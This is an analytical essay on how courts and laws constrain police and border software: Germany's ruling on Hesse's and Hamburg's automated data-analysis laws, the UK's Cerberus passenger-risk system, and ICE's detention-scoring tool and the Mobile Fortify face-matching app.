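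The court also decided who must set these limits. Normally, a vague police power becomes clearer over time, as people challenge its use and judges interpret it. But people whose records go through a data platform rarely find out, so few of them can sue. The legislature must therefore decide which datasets police may use, how far they may load them automatically, and what basic methods of analysis they may apply. It may leave technical details to the authorities, which must then write general rules, publish them and document their use. This gives the main choices to elected legislators, whereas Citron complained that in American agencies programmers were making policy without authority.

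The court found both laws unconstitutional because they set almost no limits on data or methods, and because they allowed precautionary searches on grounds that fell far short of an identifiable danger. Hamburg's legislature had tried to exclude more ambitious uses by replacing the term "data analysis" with "data interpretation", but the judges found no significant difference between the two. The states also argued that police did not use the full power the laws gave them, and that current technology would not let them. The court did not accept this defence, because it assessed the laws by what they permitted.

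The Constitutional Court declared Hamburg's provision void. Hesse could keep using its own provision until 30 September 2023 at the latest, on stricter conditions. Police needed specific facts suggesting that someone had already committed a particularly serious offence, and had to expect similar offences that would endanger life, limb or the state. They had to justify each search in writing, and could not use data from phone surveillance, undercover officers or similarly intrusive sources.

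### New laws and new complaints

Both sides could claim some success. BDK, a detectives' union, stressed that the ruling confirmed police may use automated analysis to prevent serious crime. *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* (Bäuerle, 2026) describes a wave of legislation after the ruling, in which Hesse and Hamburg revised their laws and the federal government and other states drafted their own.

Hesse's new law took effect on 12 July 2023. It lists the datasets that police may use and bans connecting the system to the internet, though officers may add internet data by hand. It excludes data from bugged homes and remote computer searches. Officers must give reasons for their searches, and the system must keep logs. The law also adds an identifiable danger of offences "of considerable significance" as a ground between the two old ones, a concrete danger and the prevention of crime.

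Whether this is enough depends on which row of the court's scheme applies. The new middle ground requires an identifiable danger but covers a broad list of offences. The preventive ground is limited to serious offences but has a lower threshold. Either ground might justify a less serious intrusion, but neither would justify a serious one. The law's constitutionality therefore depends on whether its limits on data and methods have actually made the analysis less intrusive.

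Singelnstein's *Verfassungsbeschwerde* (2024), a new constitutional complaint on behalf of six people, argues that they have not. Some of the complainants are activists or football fans who have often come into contact with the police. According to the complaint, the law still leaves open which data and methods may be used, does not exclude AI and contains no precautions against discrimination. It quotes Bäuerle's legal commentary, which calls the changes a "wordy sham restriction". The text of the law does exclude the case records of uninvolved people from the analysis. But the ministry had told the court in 2022 that nobody in the case management system was uninvolved, so how much protection this exclusion gives depends on who defines "uninvolved".

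Bavaria's interior minister, Joachim Herrmann, responded to the ruling by promising a legal basis for VeRA, the state's Gotham-based platform. euro security (2023) reports that he also promised to inform the state parliament about a review of the source code by the research institute Fraunhofer SIT. A complaint against the resulting provision, GFF's *Verfassungsbeschwerde Art. 61a BayPAG* (2025), followed in July 2025. An older complaint, against the law in North Rhine-Westphalia, was still pending when Singelnstein filed his. As of September 2026, Bäuerle counted complaints against two of the laws passed since the ruling.

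Federal bills would extend automated analysis to the Federal Criminal Police Office and the Federal Police. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that the bills do not stop officers from searching everyone's data to find a few suspects, and leave questions about discrimination, human control and legal protection unanswered. Pfeffer (2026), in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts*, classes the analysis tools as generally high-risk under the EU's AI Act.

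Several states have been reconsidering Palantir as their supplier. In autumn 2026, North Rhine-Westphalia chose Lens, a program from the Munich company Celonis, to replace Palantir's, and its interior ministry said that Lens was also cheaper. The Bayerische Staatszeitung reports that Bavaria will keep VeRA for now. The VeRA contract runs until April 2027, with up to four one-year extensions, and the Bavarian ministry expects to need at least one. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Trotz NRW-Ausstieg*, from 3 December 2026, says that Baden-Württemberg's Palantir system should be ready by the end of the year, while the state looks at alternatives. Hesse's licence is due to expire in 2027, and Rath (2026) reports in *Der „Einstieg in den Ausstieg“ von Palantir* that the state's interior minister, Roman Poseck, is open to leaving the company.

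### Whether a law can control changing software

Some legal limits apply no matter how the software changes. For example, any update that connected Hesse's platform to the internet would be illegal, whatever its purpose, and an engineer can check for a connection. A ban on risk scores for individuals would work in much the same way. Such limits also remain when the supplier changes, since a state's police law applies to Lens as it did to Gotham. This is a good reason to judge a law by what it permits, as the court did. Police who promise to use only the milder functions can change the settings later, and nobody outside the force can use the promise to stop them.

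Limits that require software to sort people or data are much weaker. Even before the ruling, Hesse's law required police to label data to show where it came from and what they could use it for, but the law contained exemptions, which police used widely. At the hearing in December 2022, when the platform had been running for years, everyone who addressed the point agreed that no labelling was taking place and that the case management system could not do it.

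The new law leaves the details of labelling and user roles to administrative rules, which the executive can change without a vote in parliament. Singelnstein argues that Hesse has delegated more than the court permitted. Some delegation makes practical sense, because a parliament cannot amend the law for every software release. But it works only if the published rules are detailed enough for an outsider to check the system against them.

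Nicklas (2026), in *Unwissen schützt vor Verantwortung nicht*, warns that parliaments may know too little about the software to hold governments responsible for it. A source code review like Bavaria's helps, but it covers only the version that the reviewers saw. Kelber (2026), in *Gläserne Bürger:innen, abhängiger Staat*, wants open systems that independent experts can inspect, which would make it easier to repeat such reviews. Ruschemeier and Mühlhoff (2026), in *A New Operating System of the State*, point out that a platform also influences what information officials see. That influence would still be hard to regulate, because a statute can hardly specify which of several hundred connections should appear at the top of a screen.

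Hesse's law lets the police's own data protection officer make random checks. At the earlier rate of 14,000 cases a year, checking one in a hundred would mean examining 140 searches, each with its written reasons and logs. That is feasible and could reveal bad habits, but it would miss most individual mistakes.

Limiting which databases are connected is more dependable, because an auditor can check the connections without judging thousands of searches. It would also partly address the objection in Botta's *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank* (2026), which argues that permanently pooling the records of victims, witnesses and bystanders is a serious intrusion even before anyone runs a search. In *Die Analyse vergisst nichts* (2026), Bergemann and Kinz find it hard to understand why legislatures have made so little use of this option. Hesse's evidence suggests one reason. The case management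 system is the obvious database to disconnect because it holds most of the data on people who are not suspects, but the police value it highly for new information they cannot find elsewhere.

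## The UK border system Cerberus and the standard of reasonable suspicion

The German court found that Hesse and Hamburg had written too few limits on police software into law. In Britain, a treaty with the EU already set legal limits, and border officials had to build them into a program called Cerberus. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, uses Cerberus to pick out passengers and goods for border officers to examine. Under the treaty, the Home Office may keep a visitor's airline data after the visitor leaves only if it has "objective evidence" of a risk. The treaty also requires the Home Office's automated searches to target people who might be under "reasonable suspicion" of terrorism or serious crime.

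Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche, in *The Legal Infrastructures of UK Border Control*, trace how the software encodes both tests. In 2022 and 2023 they held three group interviews with six senior policy officials and data engineers from the Home Office and BAE Systems, the defence company helping to build Cerberus. Given their roles, the interviewees knew more about what the builders intended than about what happens at an airport. The study does not measure how often Cerberus is right, and some of what the interviewees described was still a plan.

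### Known names and unknown risks

The Home Office uses Helios to check travellers against a watchlist, and Cerberus to search travel data for patterns to find people no agency has listed. These systems replace the Warnings Index, a watchlist from 1995, and Semaphore, which began as a pilot in 2004. The Home Office's *Digital Services at the Border (DSAB) accounting officer assessment* (2022) describes Semaphore as suffering from obsolescence.

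One Home Office unit ran the Warnings Index, entering names by hand and reviewing them before circulating them. Under Helios, the police, the national security agencies and the Home Office each keep a separate list and apply their own criteria for adding someone. If two agencies give officers conflicting instructions about the same person, the software ranks the instructions, and a human intervenes only when the ranking fails. At the time of the interviews, Helios had no audit trail. A traveller disputing a listing would face several agencies, each with its own idea of risk.

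Cerberus combines visa records, criminal records and watchlists with passenger name records, which are the booking data that airlines hold, such as contact details, payment details and the names of travelling companions. The software produces leads, a Home Office targeting team reviews them, and frontline officers act on the ones the team approves.

### Legal tests from a dispute about Canada

Both tests go back to Opinion 1/15, a 2017 opinion by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) on a draft agreement to send European passenger data to Canada. The court found that storing all passengers' data after they had left Canada went beyond what was strictly necessary. According to SCL's *CJEU Declares EU/Canada PNR Agreement Invalid*, however, Canada could keep a passenger's data for up to five years if objective evidence suggested that the person might still present a risk of terrorism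 or serious transnational crime.

The draft never took effect, but the standards the court set in its opinion reappeared in the Trade and Cooperation Agreement, the treaty the EU and the UK concluded after Brexit. The UK had been able to keep everyone's passenger data for five years as an EU member, but after leaving it had to accept stricter terms to receive the data.

The treaty text from the Council of the EU requires the UK to delete a passenger's data after departure unless a risk assessment shows a need to keep it. That need must be based on objective evidence about "certain passengers". Automated searches must use "pre-established models and criteria" that are specific, reliable and non-discriminatory. The criteria must identify people "who might be under a reasonable suspicion of involvement" in terrorism or serious crime, which includes any offence with a maximum sentence of at least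 three years. The word "might" weakens the test considerably, because a search only has to find people for whom there might be grounds for suspicion. The UK may not base a decision that significantly harms someone solely on automated processing.

In June 2022, the CJEU interpreted the EU's passenger-data directive in a case brought by the Belgian organisation Ligue des droits humains. According to the court's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-817/19* (2022), the ruling limits the directive's powers to what is strictly necessary. The court ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria or their weights without human intervention or review, a concern the German judges took up eight months later. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the exact scope of the CJEU's ban is debatable, since much depends on what counts as review. European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger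 Name Record Directive* explains that someone must also check every positive match individually by non-automated means.

The directive no longer applied to the UK, but Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche treat the ruling as an elaboration of the rules that the treaty took from Opinion 1/15. The EU's own rules are now clearly tighter on which databases authorities may use. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, authorities in the EU may compare passenger data only with databases of people or objects that are sought or under alert. The treaty lets the UK compare the data with any reliable, up-to-date database that it uses for the treaty's purposes, which leaves room for a system that draws on as many sources as Cerberus.

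### From objective evidence to fifteen indicators

Parliament made the first change to the "objective evidence" test, before programmers worked with it. Under the *European Union (Future Relationship) Act 2020* (2020), the authority handling passenger data may keep it on the basis of "a risk assessment based on objectively established criteria". Evidence is normally about a person, such as a payment that links her to a smuggler, but criteria describe a category, and a passenger can meet them just by resembling other people in it. The treaty also mentions a risk assessment, but makes evidence the basis for it.

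Parliament also applied the duty to delete only to people who live abroad and are not UK nationals. The treaty just says "passengers". However, when the departure date is unknown, the treaty uses the last day of the passenger's lawful stay instead, which suggests that the negotiators were thinking of visitors.

The Home Office then had to write the deletion rules into a system designed to keep everything. A policy expert turned the law into business requirements, and developers coded them. To decide which data to keep, the team studied which records the operational agencies had looked at and what those records had in common. By the time of the interviews, it had settled on fifteen such characteristics. Cerberus used these risk indicators to sort data into red, amber and green, and so select what to delete. An interviewee compared the old arrangement to a bucket of data and the new one to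 a bucket with holes that would let the "green stuff" out.

This method turns past official attention into a proxy for risk. If officers had spent years opening the records of young men who flew in from one city, arrival from that city would be common in the records they had viewed, even if they had never found anything. An indicator would be much closer to evidence if the team kept it only where it had led to finds. Even then, it would be evidence about a group, while the treaty's test concerns particular passengers.

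One of the designers complained that the treaty "was not written by a data analyst". Deletion has a real drawback, because the Home Office may learn something next year that changes how it sees a passenger who looks harmless today, and by then the record will be gone. But the same argument applies to every passenger, so accepting it would mean keeping everyone's data, which the court had refused to allow.

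The treaty requires an independent body to review the UK's approach to retention every year. It also let the UK keep data that it should have deleted while it rebuilt its systems, provided that it blocked officials from using that data. The EU-UK Partnership Council's *Trade and Cooperation Agreement Partnership Council Decision 2 for 2022* (2022) extended this exemption for the last time, to 31 December 2023. The Home Office was therefore developing its indicators as that deadline approached.

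### What amber means

The colours also determine whom officers look at. The interviewees described reds as people who pose a threat and should mostly be on a watchlist already. Greens are "really boring" and can pass. Ambers have done nothing illegal but have done "something abnormal". One analyst said a good result for Cerberus would be to increase the number and proportion of ambers.

Reasonable suspicion has to be suspicion of something specific. Under the treaty, the question is whether someone might be involved in terrorism or serious crime, but amber means only that a journey is unusual. People make unusual journeys because a parent is dying, or because they have changed jobs or found a cheap fare with two connections. An unusual journey could be one of several facts that together justify suspicion, much as Ferguson argued for forecasts of where crime will happen, but someone still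 has to find the other facts.

The Home Office also planned to add a network graph, which would link passengers to other people and things in the data. A senior analyst described a woman who "pops up green" on every individual check but fits a profile of vulnerable travellers once the system includes its other data. Officers "might have a chat" with her. The analyst called this "not quite guilt by association, but a concern by association".

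Few people would object to the conversation in this example, since its aim is to protect the woman. But the graph would work the same way with a profile of drug couriers, and the conversation might then become a search. The treaty sets a single test for automated searches, apart from exceptional cases such as a risk of death or serious injury. That exception would not cover a possible courier, though it might cover a vulnerable traveller.

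### Rules from officers' experience

The first rules in Cerberus came from the people who already worked at the border. Business analysts asked them what risk looked like and what they searched for in the data, and the team turned the answers into rules. One interviewee said that if officers at the port of Dover reported that red cars always carried cocaine and blue cars always carried heroin, "we can put that into the system".

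The designers did this partly because experienced officers know patterns that have worked before. They also worried that staff would reject the system. An earlier project, e-Borders, had collapsed in 2010, and officers feared that a new machine would take their jobs. Officers were more likely to trust software whose rules looked familiar.

Building officers' expertise into Cerberus can also build in their prejudices. One interviewee acknowledged that a "copper's nose" for risk can amount to thinking that people from a certain country who look a certain way are "a bit dodgy". If such a hunch becomes a rule in Cerberus, it can affect everyone whose data fits, not just the travellers one officer meets.

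In the next stage, the team planned to use machine learning to give more weight to rules that led to good results, and would switch off those that didn't. This could remove some of the prejudice, because a rule based on a false stereotype should produce few finds, but that depends on how the team measures success. Suppose two rules each flag 1,000 passengers. Officers search 500 of the people flagged by the first rule and 100 of those flagged by the second, and find contraband on a tenth of the people they search in both groups. The first rule has 50 finds and the second has 10, although they are equally good at identifying smugglers. If the team counted finds per flag, it would give the first rule more weight because officers already believed in it and searched more of the people it flagged.

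The figures for success come from what officers enter in the Central Operations Platform, the interface that the targeting teams use. Its designers were replacing free text with pre-filled fields and category boxes, including one where officers record whether a target was good or not. The answers label the data for later machine learning. This saves the Home Office from paying people to label the data separately, and standard answers are easier to analyse. However, "good" describes how the stop turned out. An officer who found undeclared cash on a passenger, but thought there had been no proper reason to stop him, would presumably still tick "good".

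In the most ambitious stage, which was still far off, models would search the data for patterns no one had asked about, and staff would discard the silly ones. One interviewee's example of a silly pattern was that people travel with cheese on Wednesdays.

The officials insisted that Cerberus was still a rules-based system and did not rewrite its own criteria. If they were right, the Ligue des droits humains ruling would permit it, and would also permit automated tuning as long as a person reviewed each change. Written rules are also easier for an outsider to check. Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche reply that the rules are only temporary summaries of patterns in the data, and that the team expects to keep revising them. That makes them harder to challenge than a fixed rule, since the version that flagged a traveller in March may be gone by June. Keeping a dated copy of each version would solve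 much of this problem.

### From a bag of cash to past travellers

A senior official explained how a single find can produce a rule. At an airport, a dog barked at a departing passenger's bag, and officers found a large amount of cash inside. They arrested the passenger and studied the booking. They could then use its characteristics, such as the route and the travel agent, to write a rule that flags similar bookings.

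They also applied the rule to old travel data and found the names of people whose bookings matched but who had flown on days when there was no dog. "We now watchlist those names," the official said, and officers could then look out for those people as well as the pattern. According to the official, this produced "lots more cash".

The method may well catch couriers, because a criminal group that books ten trips through the same agent leaves ten similar records. It will also flag that agent's other customers on the route. Once their names are on the watchlist, Helios can treat them as known risks, and an officer who sees the alert may assume that somebody has evidence against them personally, when all that connects them to the crime is a similar booking.

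The law may not allow every step with EU data. The treaty normally requires a court or independent body to approve the use of retained data for anything other than border checks. It makes exceptions for urgent cases and for developing or verifying the search criteria. The second exception covers writing the rule but not using it to name past travellers. To run that search, the Home Office would have to treat it as a border check, show urgency or get approval.

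The people affected might not find out. Under the 2020 Act, the passenger-data authority must notify someone when it uses their EU data with independent approval or in an urgent case, unless the notice would harm an investigation. It has no such duty when the authority itself uses the data for border checks or to develop criteria.

### Ten to fifteen seconds

The officials all stressed that people make the decisions. One said it "cannot happen" that officers examine someone "because the machine said so". The treaty, the British statute and the Ligue des droits humains ruling all require some human involvement, and the Home Office involves people at two stages, first in the targeting team and then at the border.

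Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche report that officers have ten to fifteen seconds to decide whether to act on a lead. The screen shows them a simplified result and leaves out how the system reached it, partly to avoid overloading them. Officers can still reject a lead for their own reasons, for example because the passenger is travelling with three small children. But they cannot judge whether the grounds for the lead amount to reasonable suspicion, because they don't see those grounds.

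The volume of traffic explains some of the hurry. BAE Systems (2023) puts it at 300 million passenger journeys and 385 million tonnes of freight a year. An interviewee said the point of Cerberus was to whittle all the data down to the interesting one per cent. If one per cent of passenger journeys produced a lead, officers would have about 8,200 to review each day. At fifteen seconds each, that is 34 hours of work, or five people working eight-hour shifts. At five minutes each, it is about 685 hours, or 86 people. The one per cent was probably a figure of speech, but the calculation shows that proper review depends on staffing and the number of leads, so more ambers would make it harder.

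One interviewee defended the short review more frankly than the others, saying that officers cannot all be data scientists and have to stop people before they leave the airport. "We're doing the thinking at this end," the interviewee explained, and the officers act on it. The remedy would be to test each new model as strictly as a new medicine before anyone used it.

Good testing would help, and it might prevent more mistakes than a hurried glance at a screen. A test can show that a rule finds smugglers more often than chance does, but reasonable suspicion is about whether there are grounds to suspect the passenger at the desk. If the team does the thinking when it writes the rule, it has decided in advance whether there are grounds to suspect each person the rule will flag. Whether this breaks the treaty depends partly on what counts as a significant harm. A few polite questions probably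 don't count, but missing a flight during a long search might.

### Halal meals and flights to Jeddah

The treaty forbids the UK from processing sensitive data, such as information about race or religion. The Home Office asks airlines not to send this data and deletes any that arrives, for example a passenger's request for a halal meal.

The rest of the booking may still reveal the passenger's religion. Sullivan and Van Den Meerssche discussed this with two officials, using the example of a pilgrim travelling to Saudi Arabia. The officials said that Cerberus had no rule singling out Jeddah, the Saudi city through which many pilgrims travel. They said it applied the same checks to everyone's data to find abnormal behaviour, and they saw this as a protection against bias.

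However, the two officials described different tests. The first compared a journey with other people's, which makes a pilgrimage normal because many people make one. The second compared it with the traveller's own history, so if nine in ten of someone's flights went to Majorca and the latest went to Saudi Arabia, that flight would stand out. A British Muslim who usually holidays in Spain and makes the pilgrimage once in a lifetime would look normal on the first test but unusual on the second. This shows why removing the meal order is a weak safeguard, though it doesn't prove that Cerberus flagged pilgrims, since a single odd flight might not be enough.

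The officials understood that training data could bias a model. One said that a model trained on police stop-and-search records would look for young black men regardless of where the risk was, because it would have learned to from that data. But they treated bias as something to deal with once machine learning was in use, even though officers were already supplying the rules and labelling the data. The Home Office checked that data was complete and that nobody misused it, but an interviewee said that auditing it for bias was "a longer-term thing" because the team was still building the basic system. A Home Office advisory group on biometrics and forensics had drafted ethical principles that might have applied to Cerberus, but its members told the researchers that the department had given them low priority.

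### Cerberus since the interviews

Parts of Cerberus were in live use by July 2024. The Home Office's *Cerberus project Accounting Officer Assessment* (2024) gives the project's whole-life cost as £241 million and says the department was bringing work in-house from large suppliers. Computer Weekly's *Home Office partners with BAE Systems on border analytics* reports that BAE's £38 million contract was due to end in August 2025. Moving the work in-house should make it easier for the Home Office to inspect and change the rules, although the interviewees had said the department already owned everything the contractors built.

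The department's data protection office had reviewed the programme and found it "moderately compliant" on data governance, and the Home Office says the programme has since acted on the recommendations. The Home Office also says it is working to ensure that its use of data is even-handed and does not prejudice protected groups, but the assessment contains no results from a bias audit and no error rates for passengers. The benefits it lists are mostly forecasts, including the seizure of an extra 2.5 tonnes of class A drugs a year.

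The Home Office and the tax authority, HMRC, were still discussing how to interpret existing legislation on the data HMRC shares, and how far Cerberus could process that data. The Home Office had also asked for new legislation to allow bulk exchanges, so on this question, at least, officials were asking Parliament for authority before building the function.

*Cerberus programme* (Romeo and Wood, 2025), a letter appointing a new head from November 2025, gives the programme's planned end date as 31 March 2030. It describes a single system for passengers and freight across all forms of transport. The five objectives are to intercept more threats or do so with fewer staff, make officers more efficient, avoid interruptions to the service, spend less on technology and cause less disruption to the public. The letter also records £0.8 million for monitoring and evaluation. By comparing how often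 officers stopped people of different nationalities and how often those stops found anything, the evaluators could start the bias audit that the interviewees had put off.

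## US immigration enforcement: a detention recommendation and a face-matching app

When Cerberus flags the wrong traveller, that person is usually searched or misses a flight. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people living in the United States, uses software in decisions that can put someone in jail for weeks or months. One program recommends whether to detain someone ICE has arrested. Another, a phone app, matches a stranger's face to government records and shows the officer an immigration status.

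### Turning flight risk and danger into points

The Immigration and Nationality Act requires ICE to detain some people, including those with certain criminal convictions. It says the government "may" detain many others while their deportation cases are pending, and "may" release them on conditions or on a bond of at least $1,500. A regulation lets an officer release someone who shows that they are not a danger and will probably attend their hearings. Both tests are open-ended. The Supreme Court has read similar wording as requiring some individual consideration of each case, though it also lets the agency use reasonable presumptions. ICE has accepted in court that it must decide custody individually.

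ICE introduced the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) in 2012 to help its officers make detention decisions, and had extended it nationwide by January 2013. It guided between 350,000 and 450,000 decisions a year. The scoring rules became public only because two American scholars spent more than six years requesting and suing for them. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) sets out the rules and reports that the scholars also asked for the evidence behind the factors and weights, but received none. Koulish and Evans (2022) write that the tool was meant to curb detention by limiting it to people who posed a risk.

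The RCA combined government records with answers from an interview and produced two scores. The danger score came mainly from the person's criminal history. The flight score went up for signs that someone might disappear, such as having no stable address (two points), and down for ties to the community. The software then looked up its recommendation in a grid. For people outside the mandatory groups, the original version was:

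| | Low danger (0 to 4) | Medium danger (5 to 11) | High danger (12 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low flight risk (−5 or less) | Release | Supervisor decides | Detain, with bond |
| Medium flight risk (−4 to 1) | Supervisor decides | Supervisor decides | Detain, with bond |
| High flight risk (2 or more) | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond | Detain, with bond |

The officer recorded whether they agreed, and a supervisor made the final decision.

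A hypothetical woman crossed the border unlawfully in 2005 and has no criminal record. She lives with her family (−1), has been at the same address for more than six months (−1), has a daughter who is a US citizen (−2) and holds valid government identification (−1). In 2013, her flight score would have been −5, and the RCA would have recommended release. Without the identification, she would have scored −4, and a supervisor would have decided.

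ICE kept adjusting the RCA's rules. In January 2014, it lowered the score at which someone counted as a medium danger and treated drug possession as more serious. In a memo, it told field offices to expect fewer cases in which supervisors had to override the RCA. Evans and Koulish point out that ICE had no evidence that people it had rated low risk were going on to commit crimes. Supervisors had been detaining these people anyway, so ICE changed the scores to match. Cerberus has a similar weakness, because its designers took their risk indicators partly from records that officials had already chosen to look at.

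ICE made a larger change in February 2015, after President Obama's administration had made recent arrivals a priority for deportation. It gave 14 flight points to anyone who had entered unlawfully after 1 January 2014, when nine points were already enough for a high flight risk rating. But officials can prioritise deporting someone without any reason to think that person will miss a hearing. ICE also stopped counting several facts relevant to flight risk, such as whether the person had a lawyer or had absconded before. Some changes were more lenient, such as no longer counting minor traffic offences towards the danger score, but the RCA stopped recommending bond for anyone.

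### Removing "release"

On 5 June 2017, ICE removed the RCA's option to recommend release, so the tool could only recommend detention or refer the case to a supervisor. Referrals then fell by two-thirds. ABA Journal's *ICE risk assessment tool now only recommends 'detain'* reports that the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, said the change brought the tool into line with an executive order from President Trump. The order called for an end to "catch and release". The statute had not changed and still permitted release.

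ICE seems to have made the scoring harsher at the same time. NYCLU's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Enforce the Preliminary Injunction* (2020), a court filing by the New York Civil Liberties Union and its co-counsel, says that the 14 points now went to everyone who had entered without inspection, whatever the year. The woman in the example would receive 14 points for crossing the border in 2005. If the other scores stayed as they were in 2015, her home and family would reduce her total to 11, which would still make her a high flight risk. Her circumstances had not changed since 2013, except that she had lived at her address for longer.

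ICE's defence was that people still made the decision. A spokesman confirmed the change but said that staff could override the tool, according to a news report quoted in the complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement*.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compared decisions on either side of 5 June 2017, because gradual changes in who ICE was arresting would be unlikely to explain a sudden jump on that date. The chance of release, with or without bond, fell from around 10% to around 5%. The RCA was now recommending detention in more than nine cases out of ten, and officers almost never overrode that recommendation. Supervisors also became more likely to reverse officers' decisions to release people.

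Automation bias does not fully explain this. Hausman found that before the change, officers had overridden well over half of the recommendations to release, so they were quite willing to reject that advice. A recommendation to release may have mattered most to an officer who already wanted to release someone and had to justify it to a supervisor. Hausman could not separate the effect of the missing recommendation from that of the new scores. ICE had also told its field offices by email that all the tool's recommendations would now comply with Trump's orders, and some officers may have been responding to the email as well as to the software.

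### The New York lawsuit

In February 2020, the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a public defence organisation, sued on behalf of people whom ICE's New York office had arrested and refused to release. The case is known as Velesaca, after one of the detainees. Hausman, then a doctoral student, analysed the office's records for the plaintiffs.

Between January 2013 and 5 June 2017, the records covered 874 people whom the RCA had rated low for both danger and flight risk. ICE released 348 of them and offered bond to another 61, a total of 47%. Between 6 June 2017 and September 2019, there were 322 such people. ICE released nine and offered bond to three, or just under 4%. The Intercept (2020) published the original complaint, which gives 3%, apparently because it leaves out the bonds. The later group had probably met a stricter test, because the new scoring made a low rating harder to get.

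This fall is much steeper than the halving in Hausman's later article. Hausman measured the change around a single date, while the lawsuit's figures are averages over several years. The office had also already become less willing to release people between 2014 and 2017, so the software change accounts for only part of the fall in New York. The plaintiffs argued that the office had also adopted an unannounced policy of releasing almost nobody.

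ICE said no such policy existed and that officers considered each person individually. It pointed out that 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests in the 2019 financial year involved someone with a criminal conviction or pending charges. That high share could explain a low release rate, but it could explain a sudden drop only if it had risen sharply around 2017, which ICE did not claim. The court's records in fact showed more arrests of people without a criminal background. In *Velesaca v. Wolf* (2020), Judge Alvin Hellerstein found that the plaintiffs were likely to prove the policy existed, and wrote that ICE "cannot credibly dispute" what its own data showed. He barred the New York office from using stricter release practices than those in place before 6 June 2017.

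Hellerstein's order did not name the RCA, and the office went on using the altered version. The NYCLU's filing quotes an ICE official who testified in November 2020 that, as far as she knew, the office had not tried to identify which of its practices had become stricter. The only change was a worksheet on which officers recorded their reasons, and nobody was assigned to review the worksheets. ICE maintained that it only had to make "individualized custody determinations", a standard that officers could meet by considering each case separately and still detaining everyone. Hellerstein had already refused to rewrite his order in similar terms, calling ICE's wording "useless".

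The parties settled in March 2022. The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022) describes the RCA as still in use nationwide. It says ICE agreed to consider release in every case, take account of vulnerabilities such as a disability, train officers and document their decisions. The terms it lists do not include restoring "release" as a recommendation the software can make.

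Release remained rare after the settlement. Newsday reports that from then until February 2025, the New York office released 0.8% of people and set a bond for 0.4%. Joe Biden was president for nearly all of that time, so the practice had outlasted the administration that began it. In 2025, Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. According to The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, he ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers and added a day of monitoring for every day it failed to comply.

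A detained person can also ask an immigration judge to reconsider custody. Evans and Koulish found that the judge, the detainee and the detainee's lawyer did not see the RCA's result, so none of them could point out a wrong score. The RCA wrongly classed some people facing deportation on domestic violence grounds as subject to mandatory detention, although Congress had left those grounds out of the mandatory detention law. ICE then told them in its paperwork that they could not have a hearing, and they had to insist on one.

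In July 2025, ICE tried to deny bond hearings to many more people. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which records changes in federal immigration policy, quotes a memo stating that "applicants for admission" could not have a bond hearing. The National Immigration Forum explains that the government had traditionally applied that part of the law to people arriving at the border or caught soon after crossing it, not to people arrested in the interior. The new reading could also cover people who had lived in the country for years.

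A federal appeals court in New York rejected this reading on 28 April 2026. Montoya-Galvez (2026), in *Appeals court rejects Trump administration's mandatory ICE detention policy*, reports that the judges considered it the broadest policy of mass detention without bond in the nation's history. Other appeals courts had accepted it, and Dinan (2026), in *Appeals court rules against ICE's expansive detention policy*, expected that the conflict might take the question to the Supreme Court. Wherever ICE's reading applies, the law would not allow ICE to release a person on bond, however low their risk score.

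### From a photograph to a legal status

ICE officers use Mobile Fortify to identify people, often before deciding whether to arrest them. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed the app. An internal privacy document, summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, describes the steps. The officer photographs the person's face with a phone, and the app sends the picture to a CBP matching service. If the service finds no match, the officer can capture fingerprints with the phone's camera and search a larger DHS database. The person cannot refuse, and DHS keeps the photographs and fingerprints for 15 years, including those of US citizens.

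When the app finds a match, its screen can show the person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration file number, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation. 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, which draws on the app's user manuals, describes this screen. An officer who reads this information as the person's legal status is relying on the answers to three separate questions.

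One question is whether the face in front of the officer belongs to the person in the record. Face-matching software measures how similar two photographs are and typically reports a match when the similarity passes a threshold. The risk of error grows with the number of photographs it searches. If f is the chance of a false match with any one stranger's photograph, a search of N photographs will produce N × f false matches on average. If f were one in a hundred million (an invented figure), a search of 200 million photographs would produce two false matches on average, whereas comparing a traveller with her own passport photograph would almost never produce one. The app does not "verify" identities, according to a WIRED article quoted in beSpacific's *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are*, and this is a well-known limit of the technology. An officer can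 reduce the risk by checking the result against other evidence.

Even if the match is right, the record may be wrong or out of date. A clerk may have merged two people's files, or a judge may have cancelled a deportation order without anyone updating the record.

The person's legal status depends on the law, not on what a database contains. For example, a child with a green card who lives with an immigrant parent usually becomes a US citizen automatically when the parent does. Nobody has to apply, so a government file may still list that person as a foreign national twenty years later. The app could then lead an officer to arrest a citizen, even if it matched the face correctly and displayed the file accurately.

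### A "definitive" match

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' homeland security committee, said ICE officials had told lawmakers that an apparent match was a "definitive" determination of someone's status. In his statement, which appears in *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App*, he said an officer could ignore a birth certificate if the app identified the person as a non-citizen. His account is secondhand and may be blunter than the instructions officers receive.

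It is reasonable to give a match some weight, because people can buy forged birth certificates or borrow real ones, and a face is harder to fake. A match with a foreign national's record is therefore a good reason to examine a document more closely, but not to disregard it. A genuine certificate of US birth is direct evidence of citizenship in nearly every case, while a match is at best evidence of which file belongs to the person.

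DHS's own policy had been more cautious. A September 2023 directive said that facial recognition used for identification could not be "the sole basis" for law enforcement or civil enforcement action, according to EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation writing jointly with the American Civil Liberties Union and other groups. The groups asked DHS whether the directive still applied. They also noted that CBP, which built the app, checks identity documents when there is a problem with a match in its own work. WIRED later reported that DHS had approved Mobile Fortify after removing its department-wide limits on facial recognition.

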